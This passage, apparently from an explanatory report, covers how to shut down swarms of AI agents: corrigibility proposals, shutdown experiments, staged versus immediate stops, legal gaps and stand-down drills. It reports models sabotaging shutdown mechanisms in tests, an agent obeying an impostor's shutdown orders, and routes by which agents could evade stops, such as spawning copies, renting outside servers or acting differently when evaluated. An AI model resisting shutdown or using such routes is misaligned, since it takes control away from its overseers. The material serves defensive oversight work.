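The method also gives the agent a reason to cause some shutdowns. In another example from the paper, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, its expected score rises to 10, because that score depends only on cases where the button isn't pressed, and the coin lands heads in all of them. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this, but considered the problem with created agents harder.

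If a rule explicitly penalizes creating unstoppable agents, a controller that would gain from such agents has a reason to search for something that does the same work but that the rule doesn't count as an agent. An instruction to prioritize keeping every worker stoppable over everything else could lead the controller to use all its resources checking and rechecking the stop function. Somebody has to decide how much normal work the company should give up for these checks, and Soares and colleagues found no satisfactory way to specify this.

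#### Later proposals

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews later work on the problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something to do so. Patience makes an agent useful for long tasks, but it can also strengthen the agent's incentive to interfere with the button.

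Stuart Russell proposed making agents uncertain about their own goals, so that they have a reason to defer to people. Soares and colleagues had already objected to this approach on the grounds that an agent told to learn what satisfies people might discover that drugs satisfy them, and then resist being switched off because it is still following the learning rule it was given. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether the rule is right.

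Alessio Benavoli and colleagues would rank obedience to a stop above every other goal, because no finite penalty is large enough to make disobedience always unacceptable. Their solution works only if the surrounding systems can cope with the stop. If the rule also covered agents the AI creates, it could lead to the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

Vincent Conitzer suggests building an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent can't achieve this, so it does useful work as a second-best option, while one capable enough to escape its controls would shut itself down. With 100 workers, the goal would have to include shutting them down too, since a controller that seeks only its own shutdown has no reason to stop them. Perez points out that the scheme also relies on developers not building a stronger system after the first one shuts down.

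#### Controls outside the agent

Perez concludes that shutdown has to depend on controls that the agent can't change. A model only produces text, so it can't resist shutdown unless the surrounding program acts on that text. The company can therefore allow only one separate service to start workers, and have it put every worker under the same stop command. With this arrangement, the company doesn't have to specify the controller's goals perfectly. The arrangement fails if a worker can rent a server elsewhere, or use a spare password to start an agent that the service doesn't know about.

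Experiments give some reason not to rely on instructing agents to allow shutdown. Perez describes tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, doing so in up to 97% of runs. Most models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

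The cause is disputed. According to a BlueDot project write-up, researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the behavior to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. These experiments measure how a model responds to its own shutdown, but not whether the agents it has created would also stop.

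### Immediate and staged stops

Even a fully obedient system can do damage by stopping. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls heavy machinery on a building site. If it lets go of the controls as soon as the shutdown signal arrives, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

Engineers in other industries have long distinguished between immediate and controlled stops. Perez cites a standard for electrical machinery that separates cutting the power at once from cutting it after a controlled stop. Chemical plants need a controlled stop because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Under US workplace safety law, even a court that halts a dangerous operation must allow for a safe and orderly shutdown.

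| | Immediate halt | Staged stop |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The company ends all processes and cuts their access | Workers take no new jobs, finish or reverse their current steps, and then end |
| Main danger | Half-finished changes and lost services | Harm continues during the wind-down |
| Effect on an agent that evades control | It has little time to react | It has time to start copies or hide evidence |
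| Records | Unsaved logs may be lost | Workers can save them first |

The choice between a staged stop and an immediate halt depends on how much harm the faulty command does each minute. Suppose it deletes one folder every two minutes, and restoring a folder takes an hour. During a staged stop that lasts eight minutes, it deletes four folders, which take four hours to restore. An immediate halt interrupts 60 repairs. If 5% of them leave a server in a state that takes two hours to fix, the halt creates six hours of work, so the staged stop is better. If the command deletes a folder every minute, the staged stop leads to eight hours of work and the immediate halt is better.

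The company can often combine the two by blocking deletions immediately and letting the other work wind down in stages. If it suspects that agents are evading control, it should cut all their access at once, even if that means more repairs afterwards.

#### The order in which to stop

Suppose worker 41 is running a substitute database for the shop while it repairs the original. If the engineer ends worker 41 first, the shop may take payments for orders that it can't save. A staged stop could proceed as follows:

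1. **Prevent new work.** Turn off automatic replacement, the autoscaler, the timers and the queue. Don't set the supervisor's target to zero yet, because a supervisor that ends surplus workers would end all of them immediately.
2. **Block the dangerous action.** Refuse deletions at the gate and on the servers.
3. **Replace needed services.** Start a trusted database outside the workers' control and check that the shop works with it.
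4. **Stop users before providers.** Worker 17, which reads from the database, finishes or reverses its step and ends. Worker 41 ends after it.
5. **Enforce a deadline.** At 2:25, set the target to zero and end any worker that is still running.
6. **Withdraw access and check.** Cancel the remaining permissions and have a separate program look for surviving work.

If two services depend on each other, neither can safely stop first. The company must either have a replacement for at least one of them or accept an outage. It should find these circular dependencies before an emergency, while there is time to remove them.

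Lu recommends that an urgent stop go ahead without waiting for an independent check, which should follow it. Before restarting the agents, people should also check the configuration and any saved state they will reuse. If the company restores the workers with the old manual, the deletions will resume.

### Who may stop what

The engineer can carry out this plan only where the company controls the machines. In practice, one firm may provide the model, another the servers and a third the payment service. Perez identifies six places where somebody can interrupt such a system:

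| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The connection to tools and services | Company using the agents | The program may retry or use another route |
| The server that runs the agent program | That company or a cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
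| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The agent program, with requests it has already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export rules govern who may buy chips, not whether they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, while local logs may be damaged |

Perez adds that the Hugging Face incident revealed a place not on the list, the shared software store through which the agents communicated. None of the legal instruments in Perez's survey covers it.

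When a model provider cuts off access, the cutoff can be far too broad. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If the company's workers had been using Claude Fable 5 that night, they would have lost their model in the middle of repairs, with no chance to stop in stages.

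Having many places where a system can be stopped also gives impostors more opportunities. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed the stranger's orders to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it and of their authority to stop that particular work.

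#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider has to build in this ability, and the company that uses the system has to arrange the oversight.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, credit and critical infrastructure, so the article probably does not cover a system that repairs an online shop's servers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 14 is one of those duties, so providers should not have to comply with it before December 2027.

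Perez criticises Article 14 for leaving out most of what an operator would need to know. It doesn't define a safe state, say what evidence justifies a stop, or explain how several firms should coordinate one. Article 26 requires a company to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents certain risks. Authorities can in some cases order firms to withdraw or disable a system, but they can't use the Article 14 stop themselves.

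#### Other laws and proposals

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, policies and other instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is among the clearest. After a serious incident, developers and providers must take technical measures to correct, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can also require a suspension.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop their models and cut off users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. Congress has not passed the bill, and it doesn't cover the processors, the power supply or the order in which to stop things.

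Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each place, emergency powers over cloud and computing providers, and a plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every firm needed to carry out a stop. Orders would state the conditions for restarting and expire unless the authority renewed them. The proposal addresses a gap, because voluntary cooperation can break down. A participant in the joint effort by security firms and internet registries against Conficker, a computer worm from 2008, recalled that the group could not force anyone to act.

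Until such a law exists, the company can put these duties in its contracts. It might require the cloud provider to answer an emergency call within five minutes, and the payment company to freeze pending refunds on request. But a contract doesn't settle who pays for the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts and legislators have not resolved whether the person responsible for an orchestrator should be strictly liable (liable even without fault) for its whole swarm.

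### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test its shutdown plan by practising it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. The article argues that agents should have no access to the organisation's systems until they pass, and that organisations must test them as a team.

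Testing shutdown on the whole team is essential, because a worker tested alone has no other agent to take over its job. A worker may stop in all 100 separate tests, but in the full system the supervisor may replace it within ten seconds. The Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* asks defence programmes to show under stress that they can withdraw authority from every delegated process, that independent records confirm this, and that people can keep essential functions going without the AI.

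In a useful drill, the company would run all 100 workers on copies of its servers, together with the supervisor, autoscaler, queue and timers. It would disconnect one worker, let another pass on a password, and give the stop order at a random moment. It would then reboot the servers and keep watching for longer than the longest timer or permission lasts. A ten-minute check would miss a timer that restarts a server after an hour.

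Passing a shutdown drill would show that the stop worked for these versions of the agents, with these tasks and connections, and how long it took, but not that failures are rare. If 30 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successful drills in a row, and the figure applies only to situations like those in the drills. Requiring an organisation to be sure the stop will work before it grants any access is therefore too strict to meet literally, but the organisation could grant harmless permissions first and add riskier ones as the evidence grows.

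Agents may also behave differently in a drill because, as Lu warns, a capable agent may detect an evaluation and change its behavior. The company can rely less on the agents' cooperation by adding a simple program that ignores every stop order, tries to start copies of itself and keeps requesting deletions. Stopping that program is a harder test of the outside controls than stopping obedient agents. A more capable agent might still find a way around the controls that the program's author did not think of.

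The people who give the order need practice as well. Perez cites a finding from aviation that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. At a Boston-area station in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but a drill can measure whether staff act on a warning. At OpenAI, on-call staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue.

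The company should repeat the drill whenever it changes the model, the permissions or the software that manages the workers. For instance, a system that passed the drill a week ago could restart its workers after a shutdown if the company has since added an autoscaler.
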